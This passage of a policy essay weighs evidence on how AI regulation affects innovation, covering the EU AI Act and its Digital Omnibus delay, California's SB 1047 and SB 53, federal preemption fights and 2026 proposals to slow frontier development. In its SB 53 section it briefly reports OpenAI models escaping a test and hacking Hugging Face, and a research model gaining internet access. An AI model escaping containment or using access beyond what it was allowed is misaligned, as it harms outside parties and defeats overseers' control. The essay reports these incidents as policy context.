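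The same paper challenges the claim that Europe loses its inventors to America. Each year from 2018 to 2022, EU applicants filed 22 to 47 more AI patents on American inventions than American applicants filed on European ones. But the data classify inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as American, and the European side of the comparison omits people who have left.

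### Three studies of the proposal's effects

Researchers have also looked for changes after April 2021, when firms first saw the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević counted AI patent applications. Graham and Nur Akcan studied AI medical devices in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (2026). A third analysis used the company database Crunchbase to compare the founding of AI start-ups in the EU and the United States.

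| Evidence | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomić and Dragičević | Core AI patent applications | 2016–2020 average against 2021 | EU up 97.9%, US up 78.6%, rest of world up 102.3% |
| Crunchbase records | Founding of over 55,000 AI start-ups | 2005–2023 | EU falls relative to US |
| Graham and Nur Akcan | Approvals, patents and venture funding for AI medical devices | Six years | No sustained significant change, except in OECD data |

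The patent comparison is the weakest of the three as evidence about the Act. It has only one year of later data, and nearly four months of that year came before the proposal. Many of the applications filed after the proposal must have covered inventions already under way. Comparing one year with the average of the previous five also picks up any growth that had started earlier. If a region's AI patents had grown by 28% every year, this comparison would show a rise of about 97%, even though the trend had not changed.

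Tomić and Dragičević also ran a more careful test, called synthetic control. They built an imaginary EU from a weighted mix of other countries (half of it the United States, the rest Britain, South Korea and Switzerland) whose AI patenting had followed a similar path before 2021. Afterwards the real EU did better than the imaginary one by 3.8 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the exercise for each of 11 other countries, as though each had proposed the Act. The EU ranked seventh of the 12, a p-value of 0.583 (7/12), so a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

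Their GDPR result also depends heavily on which patents they count. EU patents in privacy technology grew by 22.6% after that law, against 47.4% in the United States. When they kept only "high-quality" patents, EU growth was higher, at 70.9% against 44.2%. But the filter keeps patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which favours Europe because its countries are small. A team from Belgium, France and the Netherlands would pass, while a team from three US states would not. The filter may therefore measure cross-border cooperation more than quality.

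Even if AI patents did rise, subsidies might explain more of the increase than regulation. The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research, and Tomić and Dragičević found that this support and the new rules moved together too closely for their effects to be separated. They acknowledge that their AI result reflects regulation and funding combined.

The start-up figures, by contrast, show a relative decline in the EU that held up under several checks. The GDPR's arrival in 2018 had only a slight and temporary effect. One explanation for the decline is that founders expected high compliance costs or did not know what the final law would require. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off an investment boom centered on the United States, which could have produced the same pattern. As with venture deals after the GDPR, the comparison also counts a founder who chooses New York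 over Paris twice, as a loss for the EU and a gain for the United States.

Graham and Nur Akcan found no lasting drop in approvals after the AI Act was proposed in April 2021. The finding is all the more reassuring because a stricter EU law on medical devices took effect a month later and could have reduced approvals by itself. However, device makers were already used to conformity assessments, so the Act adds less to their work than to that of a start-up selling hiring software, which may never have needed a quality system.

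These results may be compatible, since established companies can file more patents while fewer people start new firms. I would expect roughly that pattern from a law with high fixed costs, and it would fit the GDPR studies, in which small companies suffered most. I put more weight on the start-up decline than on the patent growth, because the evidence for it includes more years of later data and concerns the firms most exposed to the cost. But all three studies measure reactions to a proposal. Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk duties affect innovation, because no firm has had to follow them.

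### The Digital Omnibus

The duties were to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that firms needed were not ready. A developer that follows an official European standard can presume that its system complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the developer has to work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy, for example. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

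In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on June 29, 2026. The law postponed duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and lets the Commission limit the Act where other product laws already contain similar requirements (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

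Some of the changes made the Act stricter. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. On the same day, developers of older content generators lost their exemption from marking output as AI-generated, two months sooner than the Commission had first proposed.

Few people were satisfied. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies told Politico that the EU's wider simplification drive was too slow, too costly and too complicated. Digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Civil society groups had already warned Hacker and colleagues that simplification must not weaken protections, especially against biometric surveillance. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems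 and that the Omnibus did not fix this. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time.

The postponement did settle the starting date. In early 2026, before legislators had approved the delay, a developer of hiring software could not be sure whether the duties would begin that August. The Commission had also wanted the date to depend on when the standards were ready, which would have been harder to plan around than the fixed dates legislators chose.

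It is still unclear what the duties will require in practice. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonized standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts about 35 planned standards and estimates that a firm needs six to twelve months to implement one. A hiring-software developer therefore needed the standards by December 2, 2026 if implementation takes a year, or needs them by June 2027 if it takes six months.

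If the standards come later than that, the EU will face pressure to postpone the duties again, as firms can foresee. Firms that prepared for August 2026 spent the money earlier than they had to, because the deadline moved by 16 months. A second delay would give firms even less reason to prepare on time, and investors would still not know what a compliant product costs to build.

The delay could also change when firms release products. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later significantly change the design. A firm therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements. Meanwhile, employers can keep using hiring software that has not gone through the Act's checks, although discrimination and privacy law still apply. The cost estimates leave out any harm this causes to job applicants.

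Postponement was probably still better for innovation than enforcing the duties in August 2026 without standards, because small firms would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the rules meant. Whether the delay reduces uncertainty for long depends mainly on whether the standards arrive by mid-2027.

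## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's governor vetoed a strict AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a much lighter one, SB 53, in 2025. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, which concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The EU, by contrast, passed a strict law and then postponed its heaviest duties.

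### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

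SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm. They would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for material such as trade secrets. Before release, they would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

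SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue developers for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill required "reasonable care", which courts would have judged partly by comparing a developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors. No court had done this for an AI model, so developers would have had to guess how much care was enough.

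### Predictions and replies

I think the most plausible prediction was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She predicted that developers would then stop sharing their models, which would hurt the academics and small companies that build on them.

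The final text partly supports this. If someone else fine-tuned a copy using less computing power than the threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the copy did not pose an unreasonable risk. A company that has published its model cannot watch for misuse and cut it off, as it could if it only sold access. But the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

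Opponents also said the bill would burden startups. Supporters replied that it exempted nearly all of them, since very few could spend $100 million training one model. That answers the worry about compliance costs but not Li's point, because an exempt startup is still harmed if a large developer stops publishing the model its product relies on.

Others predicted that companies would leave. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener answered that the bill applied to developers wherever they had their headquarters. A company that moved to Texas would therefore have gained little if it still sold its model in California. The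 company might instead have withheld a model from Californians, as Meta and Apple have done with some products in Europe.

Wiener also called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If so, the added cost would have been small at first. But the law would have prevented companies from dropping those commitments once they became expensive, so it would have cost the most where it changed what a company did.

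Legislators had already softened the bill considerably. The March 2024 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have set up a state body to oversee the development of these models. By August, legislators had replaced the planned regulator with a nine-member board that would mainly approve regulations. They had also changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to reasonable care, removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited most civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They added the $100 million and $10 million minimums as well. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

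### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their risk. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology.

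Newsom warned that the bill might curtail innovation, but he did not estimate by how much or repeat the prediction that companies would leave. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. He closed by calling for protection "without unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology." This is close to the IEEE committee's wording in 2016, and like the committee, he gave no test for which limits are necessary.

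Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, also conflicts with the worry about startups. Addressing it would mean regulating small developers too, and they are the least able to afford compliance. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and SB 53 followed the group's recommendations. The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

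| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning |
| Developers | Same duties for all | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content, then must publish and follow it |
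| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

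SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's duty on cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. It added a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists late changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They removed audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. If the Chamber did object to the final version,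 its objections don't seem to depend much on how strict a bill is.

The revenue threshold is unlikely to discourage growth the way the French rules at 50 employees do. Even if compliance cost $5 million a year, which seems high for publishing documents that most large developers already wrote, that would be 1% of revenue for a firm just over the threshold. A smaller developer whose model passes 10²⁶ operations has to publish only basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. More firms will probably reach that level as computing gets cheaper, because SB 53 has no minimum training cost.

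Newsom's office said SB 53 would "both boost innovation and protect public safety", partly by building public trust (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The studies of privacy law found little of this effect, and SB 53 has not been in force long enough to test it.

### The first year of SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control over a model (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so promising more exposes them to more legal risk and gives them a reason to promise less.

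SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. SB 1047 would also have counted a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might well have had to report the hack within 72 hours. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener has called the gap in SB 53 a mistake.

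It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Its release checks would not have applied to models that a developer was only training or evaluating, and these models were being tested. Its cybersecurity and shutdown duties would have started before training, but whether they would have stopped the escape depends on how well OpenAI would have carried them out.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state was already investigating the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta served it with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, calling OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public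 nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026) and alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal idea than AI regulation, so even under a light AI statute, a developer can face a large lawsuit whose outcome is hard to predict.

The industry kept growing under SB 53. OpenAI kept releasing models, and by September Anthropic had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. A few months of data are too little to tell whether the law has driven any companies or investment out of the state. California also has no obvious comparison group, because frontier AI is growing everywhere.

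Even good data on SB 53 could not show what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 lacks the provisions that most worried SB 1047's opponents: liability for modified copies, the ban on releasing risky models, and penalties that grew with training costs. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that the legislature said the major ones had already adopted. The industry's continued growth shows at most that a light disclosure law did not visibly hurt it.

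### The federal fight over state laws

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Supporters argue that differing state rules raise compliance costs, especially for small companies, and that the resulting delay helps China overtake the United States.

How much a patchwork costs depends on how different the laws are. If complying with the first law costs *C*, and each further law adds a fraction *s* of that because it differs from the first, then complying with *n* laws costs

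*C* × [1 + *s*(*n* − 1)]

If 50 states pass entirely different laws (*s* = 1), the cost of complying is 50*C*. If each law after the first is 10% new (*s* = 0.1), the cost is 5.9*C*. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). One set of documents could presumably meet many of the requirements in all three. The patchwork argument is stronger for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, because states regulate different things there and the companies are often small.

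The argument about competition with China applies to a state law only if the law noticeably slows the leading developers. SB 53 mainly requires them to produce documents. A law that could delay a release for months would matter more, particularly if Chinese developers faced nothing similar. The size of the effect would still depend on how far ahead American companies are and how much of their work the law delays.

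Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

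An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has fought every federal preemption effort since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right about the president, but agencies can sometimes override state law, though only if Congress has given them the power to do so.

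The order may therefore make the problem worse for now, as the Brookings review warned. A developer still has to comply with SB 53, but it cannot know whether the law will survive a federal challenge. It may delay hiring compliance staff it might soon not need, or hold back a product until the courts decide. Supporters of the order can answer that a few years of litigation are worth it if they end with one national rule, though a win against one state's law would not create that rule and would leave the other states' laws in place.

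In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal compromise that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, it would require audits of leading developers twice a year. California had dropped its own audit requirement. House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

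As of December 2026, state AI laws remain in force and Congress has not passed a general AI law. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but that a federal standard is now possible. The standard's effect would depend largely on whether it is a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which does not. A floor would do little to reduce the differences between states. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so companies will probably have to follow state laws without knowing whether they will last until well into 2027.

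Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith connect the drop to the coming change in Congress. Even if investors sold because they expected tougher rules to reduce profits, lower profits need not mean less innovation, as with the GDPR.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Through 2025, people who wanted AI regulation usually argued that it would not slow innovation much. In 2026, some of the largest developers began to argue that frontier development should slow down. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. No law required the pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded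 favorably.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also let the government control the pace of frontier development and set a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause because AI has great benefits, he thinks it can be built safely, and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He therefore wants to pair the limits with export controls and safety coordination with China.

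Each 60- to 90-day wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the older model. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, then in a 90-day wait they would do what takes 60 days with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. If the new model would triple their speed, they would lose 60. The loss is greatest when AI is accelerating research the most, which is also when Amodei thinks the risk is greatest.

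The plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by keeping out competitors.

There are good reasons for suspicion. Audits and resident evaluators are largely fixed costs, which a company of Anthropic's size can absorb far more easily than a new competitor. Anthropic has also already begun working with evaluators, so a law would impose new costs mostly on its rivals. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. But he does not want less regulation, because he thinks an unregulated race would probably lead to the worst outcomes. He also objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

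The charge applies less well to the speed limit. The limit takes effect when a company has a much stronger model, so it would usually hold back the leader first and give competitors time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose it, unless it expected to influence how officials define "much stronger".

The other explanation is that Anthropic wants a limit but would lose too much by adopting it alone. Suppose two labs would each gain 8 if both slowed down and 5 if both raced, since racing makes an accident more likely. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. A law that slowed both would give each 8 instead of 5.

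Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit for itself (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), far shorter than the wait it wants for everyone. A company that believes in the limit but fears losing ground would be expected to do this. A company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little might do the same, so the 14-day limit doesn't show which motive Anthropic has.

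Both explanations may be partly true, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The risk of capture depends more on the details of the law than on Amodei's motives. Congress could exempt small developers from the audits, as SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties, and have people with no stake in the companies set the thresholds. The argument from the two labs works only if the law slows every serious competitor. An American law would not bind Chinese labs, so the case for a long wait depends heavily on whether export controls or an agreement with China would slow them too.
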